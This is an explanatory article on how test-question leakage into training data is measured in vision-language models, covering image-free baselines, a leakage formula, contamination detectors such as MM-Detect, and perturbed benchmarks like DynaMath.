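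In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), Lin Chen and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Pro answered 42.9% of the questions in MMMU correctly without any images. They then built MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions selected from earlier benchmarks because answering them requires the image.

To separate leaks from questions that don't need the image, they compared three scores. Let *S*ₜ be the score of the language model from which the vision-language model was built, *S*₀ the score of the vision-language model without images, and *S*ᵥ its score with images. Then

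$$\text{leakage}=\max(0,\;S_0-S_t),\qquad \text{gain from images}=S_v-S_0.$$

Suppose the language model scores 30%, and the vision-language model built from it scores 42% without images and 60% with them. The leakage is 12 points and the gain from images is 18. This calculation assumes that the language model could already answer the questions that never needed an image, so any further improvement without images must come from test questions in the multimodal training data.

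This reasoning is less convincing after reinforcement learning, because training on image questions can improve a model's reasoning about text. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on multimodal data raised their model's score on the text-only AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 27.1%. Such a model would probably solve more of the image questions that can be answered from their text alone. The formula would count that improvement as leakage even if no test question had leaked.

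The formula can also miss leaks. A model that has learned to connect the diagram of the triangle with the answer 10 can't recall the answer when the image is hidden, because hundreds of other problems have the same text, "Find x." A low score without images is therefore poor evidence that the training data was clean, especially in geometry.

Training questions, like test questions, can sometimes be answered without the image. Wiedmann and colleagues had a vision-language model rate how much each item in *FineVision* depends on its image. Mathematics items scored lower than captioning items and general questions about pictures. In RLVR, the checker rewards a correct answer whether or not the model used the image. A model can therefore improve on such questions, and on similar ones in a benchmark, without getting better at reading diagrams.

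DatBench (2026), which the DatologyAI team used in *20/20 Vision Language Models*, discards questions that a model can solve without the image and rewrites multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones where possible. With MathVerse, researchers can instead compare scores across versions of each problem to see how much those scores depend on reading the figure.

### Looking for leaks in a finished vision-language model

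Contamination detectors designed for text perform poorly on vision-language models. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) tested two of them on the open model LLaVA-1.5. The first was perplexity, which is supposed to be low on text the model has seen. It was nearly the same on training questions from ScienceQA (1.45) as on MMStar (1.44), a benchmark released after the model. The paper attributes the uniformly low values to instruction tuning.

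The second detector hides part of a question and prompts the model to fill it in. With image questions, the hidden words are often visible in the picture, so the model can read them. In those cases, a correct completion is not evidence that the model memorized the question.

The paper proposes a different set of tests, called MM-Detect. For multiple-choice questions, it changes the order of the options and checks whether accuracy falls, as it would if the model had memorised that the answer was B. This check is less useful for RLVR data, where many questions have no options. Meng and colleagues, for instance, kept only fill-in-the-blank questions for training.

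The study of medical benchmarks combines several weak signs of contamination. It counts an image as a "triple hit" only if the image is unusually close to a training image, a membership test on the text suggests exposure, and the answer agrees. It found triple hits in SLAKE-En. Requiring all three signs should reduce false alarms, but reinforcement learning would weaken the text-based sign, as it does for text-only questions.

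Another approach is to alter the benchmark. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* changes the images and the questions together, for example by adding an object to a picture and rewording the question, while a judge checks that the original answer still holds. A model that relies on a remembered picture or wording should do worse on the altered version. But the altered version may also be harder, so a fair comparison needs a second model that has not seen the original.

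DynaMath (2024) changes the answers too. Its questions are small programs that generate new versions of both the figure and the text, such as a graph with a different slope. The strictest score counts a question only if the model solves every version. In Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning run, this score rose from 29.3% to 34.9%, while MathVista rose from 74.8% to 79.5% and MathVerse from 57.7% to 63.8%. Memorised answers to fixed questions can't explain the improvement on DynaMath, but practice on similar templates still could, because a remembered method also works on new versions, as it does on text-only questions with changed numbers.

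No published study appears to have compared vision-language models trained by reinforcement learning with and without known leaked image questions, so how much such leaks affect MathVista or MathVerse scores is unknown. The contamination rates above come from pretraining or fine-tuning data, and the controlled tests of leak detectors for RLVR used text-only questions. Researchers could fill this gap by adding half of an image benchmark to the reinforcement-learning data, then testing the model on both halves with the original images, without them, and with one number in each diagram changed. If the model scored higher on the trained half but lost that advantage when the numbers changed, this would indicate memorised answers. If the advantage remained, it would indicate that the model had learned how to solve those problems.
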